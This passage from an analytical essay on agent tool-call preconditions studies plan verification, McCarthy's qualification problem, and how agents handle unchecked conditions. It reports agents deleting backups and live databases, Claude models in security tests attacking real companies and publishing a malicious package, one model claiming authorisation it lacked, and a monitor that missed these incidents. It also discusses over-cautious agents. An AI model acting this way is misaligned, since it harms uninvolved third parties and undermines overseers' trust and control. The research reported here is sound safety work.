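|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 61% | 69% | 0 of 61 |
| Optional plan | 78% | 78% | 0 of 44 |
| Unverified plan to follow | 94% | 47% | 88% of 106 |
| Verified plan to follow | 94% | 94% | 0 of 12 |

Success rates alone would make the last two agents look equally good. But if *q* is the share of fully executable runs, *s* their success rate and *r* the recovery rate, then

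task success = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

For the unverified plans, the second term is 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.47, so about half of the successful runs included a call that could not work. With Llama 4 Maverick, an older open-weight model, the share was 93%, because only 10 of its 200 runs were free of errors and 138 of the others succeeded. Agents with an unverified plan may have recovered so often because the plan gave them a reason to keep going after a rejected call, but the experiment didn't test this.

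Verification produced similar gains in executability on ToolSandbox, where the share of fully executable runs rose from 48% to 94% with GPT-5.4. Task success fell from 69% to 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. Verification did not improve executability on 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer. With GPT-5.4, 93% of runs were fully executable whether or not a model had verified the plan, compared with 95% for plain ReAct. In a separate comparison on the same tasks, verification with GPT-5.4 added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task with no measurable gain.

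Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that what a customer says can make an earlier plan outdated, though they didn't test this explanation. In the migration too, checking the plan before the export could not replace a gate on the deletion.

### What a written condition leaves out

These methods can guarantee only the conditions that a person or program has written. Suppose an agent exports the customer records to a file F, then deletes the old database before loading F. Every call succeeds, so the run is fully executable by Rezaeian and colleagues' definition, even if the export was incomplete and the company has lost most of its customer records.

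A gate on the deletion can catch only the problems its condition checks for. The methods in this section would produce quite different conditions.

| Condition on the deletion | How a gate could obtain it | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| The old database exists | Extracted from the call, as in StateMirror | Deletion before any load |
| The load tool has returned a result | A function on the agent's state, as in Tool Attention | Deletion after a load that inserted nothing |
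| The list of trusted facts includes "records loaded" | A contract, as in ToolGate | Deletion after somebody has emptied the new database |
| Every old record is in the new database now | A query just before the call | Deletion of a database that other programs still read |

The bank's gate has similar gaps. As Lim and colleagues describe it, the gate requires a successful verification before any write but doesn't check whose account the write affects. If a customer proves that she is Anna and then asks the agent to close Ben's account, the gate lets the call through. A stricter condition would require the verified customer to own the account. Even then, the agent could close the wrong one of Anna's accounts, just as other agents emailed the wrong Alex.

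*Soteria* (2026), a system that combines verified planning with checks during execution, distinguishes *conformant* runs from *useful* ones. A run is conformant if it satisfies all the written specifications and every tool call meets its precondition, so an agent that does nothing could be conformant. A run is useful if the final state is what the user wanted.

An action can also be wrong because the agent doesn't yet have a good reason for it. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) points out that an agent can follow every policy and use its tools in the required order, yet still change a program before establishing that the change is needed. Its system checks whether the agent has made the observations that would justify the change and, if not, tells the agent what to investigate. A gate on the deletion could likewise require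 the agent to have looked for programs that use the old database, but only if somebody has thought to include that requirement.

Sometimes a gate catches a problem its author didn't foresee. If the company's web shop is still adding customers to the old database, a signup after the export will make the strictest condition in the table false, and the gate will correctly block the deletion. If nobody signs up that night, the gate will allow the deletion even though the database is still in use.

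## Which preconditions of an open-ended task can be written down

A gate can enforce only conditions that somebody has written, and any list of them leaves something out. John McCarthy named this the qualification problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). His example was the rule that if people get into a boat, somebody propels it to another shore and they get out, they will be on that shore. The rule fails if the boat leaks or has no oars. Even after we add those conditions, a critic can insist on another, such as that no passing hawk drops a cow turd on the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

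McCarthy returned to the problem in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, adding that the oars and rowlocks must be unbroken and fit each other. Every extra condition makes the rule harder to apply, yet anyone can still think of another. The database migration has the same problem. Its action model requires the records to be loaded and the deletion to be authorised. A critic could also require that no other program still reads the old database, that no court has ordered the company to keep it, and that the backup software won't repeat the deletion in the backups.

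### Assuming that nothing is wrong

People use boats without working through such a list. McCarthy wanted programs to do the same, with a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The program assumes that nothing does unless the facts it has imply otherwise. He called this kind of reasoning circumscription. If *A*(*P*) stands for what the program knows about a property *P*, circumscribing *P* adds the following statement for any property Φ:

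[*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*))] → ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*)).

This means that if a narrower property Φ fits all the facts about *P*, nothing outside Φ has property *P*. For example, a program given only the fact that three particular objects are blocks will infer that nothing else is a block.

In the migration, *P* could be "prevents the deletion from working as intended". Suppose the agent knows that missing records or a missing authorisation would prevent this, and that neither is missing. It concludes by circumscription that nothing prevents the deletion. If it then learns that the web shop still reads the old database, and that this is an obstacle, the conclusion no longer follows. This can't happen in ordinary logic, where adding facts never removes a conclusion. STRIPS planners make a cruder version of the same assumption by treating each action's list of preconditions as complete.

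McCarthy said that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. In a puzzle about crossing a river, the solver may assume that there is no bridge if the text doesn't mention one. At a real river, this is only a conjecture, and a program could act on it immediately or look for more facts first. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested usually acted immediately. An agent that hasn't looked for obstacles has no evidence of any, so it can assume there are none and go ahead.

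Some of McCarthy's contemporaries suggested using probabilities instead. He replied that people settle on the normal interpretation before they consider a sea monster, let alone estimate how likely one is. Boutilier's method for choosing checks has the same limit. It can weigh the chance that a listed precondition has failed, but it leaves out any precondition that nobody has thought of.

### What a short list can do

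The main reply to the qualification problem is that an incomplete list of preconditions can still be useful, because some failures are much more common than others. For example, most of the invalid calls that Shan and colleagues found involved either files and folders or Python packages.

An agent also doesn't need to list every cause of a failure to detect it. A full disk, a row limit or a dropped connection can leave records out of the new database. Comparing it with the old one reveals the missing records, even if nobody anticipated the cause.

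The comparison can do this because the company can define a complete copy exactly. Everything else it would mind losing is harder to define. Deleting the old database might stop the monthly invoices, destroy evidence for a lawsuit or erase a table that wasn't part of the migration. No single test covers all of these, so the list of preconditions is open-ended again.

The reply also leaves open how to choose the conditions. If a company repeats a job every week, its past failures are a good guide, although its logs may omit failures that produced no error. A one-off migration may have no past failures. Sometimes an agent can discover a condition by trying. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a planning benchmark, discloses some constraints only when the agent's plan violates them, and tests whether the agent can then revise the plan. This is reasonable if a failed attempt does no harm. But if the agent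 tries to delete the old database too early, the deletion will succeed, and the harm will be done before the agent can learn of the condition.

### Sorting the conditions by how to check them

The next table sorts the migration's preconditions by what checking them would require. For the question of intention, suppose the company asked the agent only to "move" the customer records and didn't mention getting rid of the old database.

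| Condition | Who could state it | What would settle it | How a proxy could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Form:* the deletion call has a valid name | The tool's programmer | The tool's schema | A valid name may belong to the wrong database |
| *Readable now:* F exists | The agent, or a program that reads the command | A directory listing | F may be empty |
| *Readable with work:* F holds every record | Someone who knows what the export is for | Comparing F with the old database, record by record | The counts may match although some records are damaged |
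| *Permission:* the deletion is authorised | The owner of the data | An answer from someone entitled to decide | The agent's account may be able to delete things it shouldn't |
| *Other parties:* no other service reads the old database | The people who run the company's systems | Answers from every team that might use it | A week without reads may only mean that the monthly invoices aren't due |
| *Intention:* "move" includes deleting | The person who made the request | That person's answer | Other users may have meant something else by "move" |
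| *Setting:* this is the test system | The people who set it up | A configuration that the agent can't change | A live server may still have "test" in its name |

An agent can check the form of a call and the state of F with its own tools, although comparing millions of records takes time. The other four conditions depend on what people know or have decided.

Permission is the easiest of these preconditions to write down. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents overstep their permission when nobody has written it down. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products deleted the backup.

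Each request had two versions, identical except for a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. In one set of paired tasks, Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs with the passage and in 17.1% of those without it. In the full benchmark of 500 tasks, removing the passage raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model compared across products. Agents therefore stay within a written boundary much more reliably than one they have to infer.

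The program around the model had an even larger effect. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products. Asking is a sensible way to establish permission because the person who answers can grant it.

The agent also has to retain the answer. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a user's emails without her approval. She believed the agent had lost her instruction to wait when it summarised its conversation history. If the harness stores permissions separately, summarising the conversation can't remove them.

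It is harder to establish that no other service uses the old database. The agent can read access logs, but they show only past use, and there may be no one who knows every program that depends on the database. The company could block access for a month while keeping the data. If a service fails, someone will probably complain, and the company can restore access. This lets the company check for remaining users at little risk, although a month-long block could still miss a program that runs once a year.

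Intention can remain unclear even when there is a rule for judging it. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which measures harm done by coding agents that complete their tasks, counts an outcome as unintended if, among other things, the user didn't explicitly request it and a careful agent could have completed the task without it. For example, a user may want an agent to delete the temporary files it created, but not unrelated files in the same folder. The rule doesn't settle whether a request to "move" a database includes deleting the original. Moving a file normally removes the original, but companies often keep an old database for a while after a migration. Whether a careful agent could complete the task without deleting anything depends on which meaning the user had in mind, so the agent should ask.

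It is especially hard for an agent to check whether it is on a test system or the live one. A good test system looks like the live one, so most of what the agent can read would be the same on both. A statement in the instructions that this is a test is only as reliable as its author. The people who run the systems can give the agent an account that works only on the test server, so that the live data is safe even if the agent is wrong about where it is.

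### Which conditions agents get wrong

In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built the simulated bank in which Lim and colleagues later tested their gate. On average, each task requires information from about 19 of the 698 documents and nearly ten tool calls. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. When the agents received all the necessary documents at the start, the best one, which used Claude Opus 4.5, still completed only 39.7%.

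The researchers had language models explain the failed runs, then grouped the explanations. They describe the four most common and informative groups.

| Failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Making unwarranted assumptions or searching inefficiently | About 23% | A customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and the agent assumes that this means credit cards |
| Misjudging how products interact | About 14.5% | The agent recommends a card that raises a savings rate, although another savings account has a higher rate anyway |
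| Ignoring a required order | About 5% | The agent files a dispute and then requests a higher credit limit, which the bank automatically rejects while a dispute is pending |
| Trusting a customer's claim | About 4% | A customer says that the bank has approved some disputes, and the agent pays the credits without checking |

A programmed gate could prevent the errors in the last two examples by testing their conditions, because the bank's policy states the rule about pending disputes and a tool can report whether a dispute is still under review. No query to the bank's database can show what the customer meant by "account", so the largest group includes a condition that is hard to write in advance. But that group also includes inefficient searches, so the 23% doesn't measure how often agents misread customers.

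The shares also don't measure how likely an agent is to make each error when it has the chance. If only a few tasks include a customer who makes a false claim, the share for that error would be small even if agents believed every such claim. The four groups also cover less than half of all failures, and the models date from early 2026 or before.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) focused on requirements that the user doesn't mention but the agent can discover by looking. They tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in a simulated iPhone environment. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user doesn't mention backups, but would expect the agent to keep files that have none. In another, two people want to share a pair of wireless earphones. The agent has to switch the sound to mono, because otherwise each person hears only one stereo channel.

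GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. The rate is low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed. In all 156 partly successful runs they analyzed, the agent could have used its tools to get the information it needed. A common error was to act on the initial state without checking for things such as calendar conflicts. Extended reasoning improved the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points, and didn't help the other models tested.

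### Asking a language model for the missing conditions

Language models have learned a lot about boats, offices and databases, so they may be able to supply conditions that a programmer forgot. Bachner and Gamliel (2025) tried this with a robot planner and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*.

The system starts with a hand-written planning model and runs an ordinary planner on it. If the planner finds a plan, the language model reviews it for common-sense problems and may write a corrected version. If the planner finds none, the language model looks for preconditions that no action can satisfy and proposes additions to the planning model, and the system runs the planner again. It stores successful plans and additions for reuse when the same starting state and goal recur.

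In one test, a robot had to heat soup, but Bachner and Gamliel had removed the action that starts the microwave. The planner correctly reported that the task was impossible, and Claude identified the missing action. However, Claude's suggested plan omits closing the microwave door before starting the microwave and carrying the soup back to the counter, as the goal requires. Running the planner again can add the return to the counter, because the soup's location is part of the goal, but it can add closing the door only if someone has written down that the door must be closed.

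In another test, the planner's seven-step plan for fetching a beer left the fridge open, and Claude added a step to close it. In a third test, the task was to identify a cube with a hidden black dot and put it on the right platform. Standard search methods either failed or took 50 to 55 seconds and examined about 275,000 states. This time a classifier triggered the call to the language model in under a millisecond, and the model produced a valid plan in 1.1 seconds. Bachner and Gamliel add that five preconditions from the language model also made the standard planners much faster, but they give no figures for this. Those preconditions didn't prevent a failure, since the planners had already found a correct plan without them.

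These examples show that a language model can sometimes find a missing condition. Bachner and Gamliel also claim a higher success rate, but they report only individual cases, with no rates to compare. They also don't measure how often the model proposes a condition that the task doesn't need.

### Conditions that don't apply

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error. It started with a question that had spread on social media, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Because an answer of "drive" could also come from a general bias towards driving, the paper also tested a version in which someone is going to the car wash to buy a gift card and should walk.

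They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, and had people confirm that the edit changed the right answer. An unstated condition applies in only one version of each pair, where it rules out the more obvious action. Selectivity is the share of answers that follow the condition when it applies minus the share that follow it when it doesn't, so a model that always gives the cautious answer scores zero. The results for the human raters and four of the ten models were as follows.

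| | Followed the condition when it applied | Followed it when it didn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied nonexistent conditions more often than they missed real ones. The comparison with people somewhat favors the people, because the same ratings were used to choose the questions. Models missed conditions mostly when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. A similar error in the migration would be to start the load on one server when F is on another.

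The researchers then told four models to list the necessary conditions before answering. Selectivity changed by between −0.04 and +0.03, and no change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With GPT-5.4, the instruction made no real difference when the condition applied, but the model followed absent conditions 5 percentage points more often. On an earlier set of questions with less closely matched pairs, the same instruction had raised GPT-5.4's score from 66% to 75%, so it would have appeared to work.

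*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), a related study by three of the same researchers, reports much greater harm. Asking models to list preconditions or break down the goal lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points when the condition didn't apply. Grading could explain part of the difference if the judge knew the hidden condition. In *The Model Says Walk*, a GPT-5.4 judge with that information marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when the condition was absent. A language model that reviews an agent's calls might make the same mistake. If its instructions require a backup before every deletion, it may stop the agent from deleting temporary test data.

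Even a good method for finding conditions may stop working in a realistic prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the car wash question with a short structured prompt, and the model mentioned that the car must be there in all 100 trials. When the same structure was part of a longer prompt like those used in products, the model mentioned this in 0 of 20 trials with one prompt and 7 of 20 with another. This result covers only one question, but agents usually work with long prompts.

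The balance also depends on how often hidden conditions apply. Suppose one applies to 5 of every 100 tool calls. A reviewer with Claude Opus 4.6's error rates would stop all 5 of those calls and about 17 of the other 95, so more than three quarters of its objections would be mistaken. That share could be lower in practice, because the researchers designed their questions to be tempting. Asking 17 unnecessary questions to prevent 5 losses might be acceptable for the deletion, but it wouldn't be for reading a file.

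The harm an invented condition does also depends on how the agent uses it. If the condition is that a recent backup must exist, the agent can check with one query, which causes almost no delay if the backup is there. If the condition is that the old database must have gone unread for the past 30 days, a gate that enforces it would always block the deletion, because the agent's own comparison reads the database just beforehand.

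A planner can also treat a proposal as a preference. Bachner and Gamliel did this with the fridge, giving the planner a small reward for leaving it closed. A mistaken preference may make a plan longer, but it can't make the task impossible. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) also treats assumptions as uncertain. Its method extracts them from a model's reasoning and accounts for that uncertainty when planning. It did better on two simulated household benchmarks than methods that relied more on communication.

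A preference is too weak for "records loaded", since the agent could still delete the old database when the condition is false. The company could have a language model suggest the conditions that must block an action, and have someone who knows the systems approve each one before a gate enforces it. Approval is especially important if the system stores its corrections for reuse, as Bachner and Gamliel's does, because it would repeat a mistaken correction whenever the same task came up.

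## What happens to preconditions that are not checked

An agent can't check every condition its actions depend on. A condition may not have occurred to anyone, a check may take too many resources, or a monitor may pass a condition when it can't determine whether it is true, as StateMirror does. The agent then acts as if the condition were true. If it is false, the harm depends mainly on whether the environment raises an error and whether anyone can undo the action.

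### Four outcomes

Suppose the agent in the database migration exports, loads and deletes without checking anything.

| Outcome | Example | What the agent sees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition holds by luck | The export was complete, though nobody counted the records | Success | None |
| It fails and the environment rejects the action | An administrator has deleted the new database, so the load can't start | An error | A few extra calls |
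| It fails and a later effect reveals it | The export stopped at a million rows, and the next day customers can't log in | Success | Two million records, unless there is a backup |
| It fails and nothing reveals it | The load skipped customers without an email address, who stop receiving the printed catalogue | Success | Lost sales that the company blames on falling demand |

The agent sees the same result in three of these cases. A company that has run fifty migrations without counting records therefore has only weak evidence that its exports are complete.

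An environment usually raises an error only if the command can't run without the condition. Loading data into a missing database fails, for example, but nothing stops an agent from deleting records that haven't been copied. Sometimes the command runs but does something unintended, as when the three exported files overwrote one another under the name `archive`.

Being able to undo the action helps only if someone discovers the problem in time. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, it can recover the two million records when customers complain the next day, but not when the first sign is a missing annual invoice, because the backup will be gone by then. Nobody will restore the records of customers without email addresses, because nobody knows that those records are missing.

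In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured which kinds of missing information lead to visible failures. They adapted 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and removed the goal, the context or the constraints from the instructions. Five models attempted each version in four harnesses, and nobody answered the models' questions. The averages were as follows.

| Information removed | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
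|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents left most tasks unfinished when they lacked the goal or the context, which a user would probably notice. Without the constraints, they finished as many tasks as before, but every finished task broke a rule. A user who checked only whether the work was finished would have seen no difference. Nobody had told the agents the rules, and the researchers had supplied tools that broke them, so this result doesn't measure disobedience.

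### A false condition about the setting

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, examines four incidents in which Claude models relied on a false condition for hours during security tests. Each model had to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model could attack. Nothing in the environment depended on the exercise being isolated from the internet, so the models got no error when they went outside it.

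In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a real company's database through one of them. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. It found real web domains, and it noted that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". One step later, it decided that it was probably in a simulation. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it treated them as part of the exercise. It never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

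Anthropic then showed each tool result from the incident, without the surrounding history, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence in isolation but interpreted it differently in the middle of the task.

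Recognising the evidence also did little to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged that they might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. It abandoned its original route only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of reruns. A check would therefore have helped this model only if the result was unambiguous.

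The timing of the reminder also mattered. When the model was reminded immediately before its next action that only the systems named in the task were in scope, it stopped in 90% of reruns. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

An internal research model reached the internet while looking for its target, which had shut down automatically. The model did check whether this internet was real, spending about 50,000 tokens on tests, but wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. Some evidence supported that conclusion, such as replies that seemed too fast. But a separate instance judged 66% of the observations to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had counted only 31%. The model broke into an unrelated system and stopped after it later recognised a real company's name. This may have been lucky, because it backed off within ten actions in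 only 5.5% of reruns from that point.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was taking part because its name nearly matched the fictional one and the test network could reach it. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, the model answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that nobody had. Adding proof that the company was real barely changed its actions, but adding a notice prohibiting access reduced the share of reruns in which it engaged the company's system from 69% to 23%.

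Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. It concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the exercise. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the test actively tried to provoke such actions.

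Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The harness could have checked the isolation before each run by trying to reach an outside address. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a test if the model unexpectedly reaches the internet. But isolation doesn't determine what a model may do when it has access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations.

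### Broad and specific monitors

Nobody can list in advance every condition that might turn out to be false, but a monitor may still detect the trouble that a false condition causes. Fernandez and Simmons (1998), in *Robust execution monitoring for navigation plans*, arranged monitors for an indoor robot in layers of increasing specificity. The broad layers cover situations that nobody anticipated, and the specific ones let the robot react quickly to particular problems. If a closed door blocks the robot, a broad monitor might detect only that it has made no progress for a minute. A monitor for closed doors could detect the cause at once, and the robot could then look for another route.

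In the migration, a broad monitor could track how many customers log in each hour. A sharp drop might reveal an incomplete export, damaged passwords or a website connected to the wrong server. But the warning would come after the deletion and wouldn't identify the cause, and a public holiday might also trigger it. Comparing the two databases after the load is faster and more precise, but it can't detect a website connected to the wrong server, so the company needs to pay for both checks.

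A broad monitor can also make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic ran the transcripts from its incidents through a monitor designed to find sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. But it would also have missed the research model's incident without the reasoning, because it detected that incident only from the model's description of the harm. Newer monitors built specifically to detect models leaving their test environment did so reliably.

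### Making errors reversible

A company can also accept that some preconditions will be false and make the resulting errors easy to undo. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this for some actions in its auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a language model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Changes to files inside the project skip this review because the user can inspect them afterwards through version control, which stores earlier versions of the files.

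A backup has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent working on a task for a test environment reportedly deleted the live database and its backups. The company running the migration should keep its backup under an account that the agent can't use.

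A backup can't recall a sent email, and restoring last week's backup loses the customers who have joined since, unless the company merges the two sets of records. Backups also need storage, and the law may require the company to erase some customer data by a certain date.

A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. For the deletion, it might list the server, the name `customers_old` and the three million records in it. This could reveal that the agent is on the wrong server, but not that the export was incomplete. Some agents also stop after a dry run without doing the task. In a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, Codex-5.1-mini ended 25.7% of its runs in the OpenCode harness with only an analysis, a plan or a dry run, and without asking the user anything.

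Making a change in stages limits the harm from a mistake. If the agent loaded a thousand customers and checked them before loading the rest, it would catch an incompatible date format early. It would still need to check the complete result, because the first batch would be too small to reveal the export tool's limit of a million rows.

### Asking a person

Agents can ask the user about a condition that no tool can check, but they have to recognise that they need to ask. An agent that does not know a restriction exists has no reason to ask about it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of underspecified runs in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. The researchers estimated how much answers would have helped by assuming that agents that received them would have done as well as with full instructions. When the goal was missing, the success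 rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, it would have risen from zero to only 3.2%, because the agents rarely asked.

Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern in 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, each worded in 32 ways. The agents asked more often as the target became less clear, since they could see several candidates and ask which one the user meant. They didn't consistently ask more when the intention was vague or a mistake could do more damage. The harness also seemed to matter. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its own harness and 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because only its own harness made asking an obvious option.

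Every question interrupts someone. *LHAW (2026)*, a benchmark that removes information from long tasks, describes the skill agents lack as asking only when the answer is worth more than the interruption. This is Boutilier's rule for checks, applied to questions that take up a person's time. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. If asked, the user could have identified the right job in seconds.

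A person who has to approve an action may know less about it than the agent does. A manager who sees only `delete_database(name="customers_old")` can't tell whether the data was loaded correctly into the new database. The request should include the number of records in each database, any differences between them, and the programs that have recently read the old one. The manager can add what the agent can't find out, such as whether a court has ordered the company to keep the data.

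People also approve requests out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run individual actions. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

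Anthropic was using these results to promote auto mode, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, asking for approval less often would not solve the problem by itself, since most testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The kind of request may also matter. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, perhaps because a plan is easier to compare with what they want than a single command is. For the migration, a manager could review the plan at the start and the evidence just before the deletion, without approving each query in between.

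### Pressing on and stopping

If nobody can answer, the agent can stop, but agents seldom do. In earlier experiments, older models rarely recognised unsolvable tasks. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) studied what it calls blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Nine models were given 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, and another language model judged the runs.

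In one task, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. There were two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name without reading it, and the script deleted all the files. Another task asked for a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk. After failing in the graphical interface, some agents tried powerful system commands, which sometimes left the computer unable to start.

On average, the judge found blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of runs, and the agents fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers refined the tasks until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, so rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. Telling the agents to pause and reflect before each step reduced blind goal-directedness from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. But some agents recognised a problem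 and continued anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the huge partition was unrealistic, then tried to create it because the user had asked for it.

Giving the agent a clear way to stop can help. In one of its experiments, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had a stop command that didn't work. After accidentally making its own target unreachable, this model tried to abort eight times during the run, and meanwhile broke into the systems of an uninvolved third party. Whoever provides a stop command should test it before the agent needs it.

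Stopping can cause problems too. If the agent stops halfway through the load, the new database is incomplete and someone has to clean it up. It is safer to stop before the load or before the deletion, when the old database is intact and a person can easily take over.

### Keeping strict rules for irreversible actions

An agent that asks, waits or stops whenever it is unsure may not be worth using. In tests by Ji and colleagues using OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs, completing 36.8% of all runs safely and overstepping its bounds in 46.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted much less often, completing 19.8% of runs safely and overstepping in 27.9%. The more cautious model thus had about 18 fewer harmful runs per hundred, but also 17 fewer safe completions. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the harm is a deleted database, but not if it is a mislabelled task.

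Anthropic faced the same choice when it trained Mythos 5. It trained one version on exercises that included impossible tasks, for which the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure. It trained another version without these exercises and also penalised it for unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably made the model more likely to misbehave. It had also worried that the exercises made the model lazy, but no longer thinks they were particularly responsible. Caution may therefore reduce usefulness less than developers expect, although this evidence comes from only one model.

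The best reply to the objection is to apply strict rules only where a mistake would be hard to undo. Auto mode works roughly this way. The agent can read files and edit the project without review, but commands that could do lasting damage are reviewed first. The review blocks only 0.4% of harmless calls, and the agent can then try another approach. If every false alarm ended the session instead, about 55% of sessions with 200 harmless reviewed calls would end needlessly, assuming false alarms are independent.

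The trade-off for the low rate of false alarms is that the review misses some actions it should block. In Anthropic's first published tests, it let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

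Someone also has to identify the irreversible actions, and agents can't be relied on to do this. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. A command's name doesn't always show whether its effects can be reversed. Loading customer records sounds reversible, but it may trigger a welcome email to three million people. Pausing the nightly backup can be undone with one command, but if someone deletes the database during the pause, data added since the last backup may be lost.
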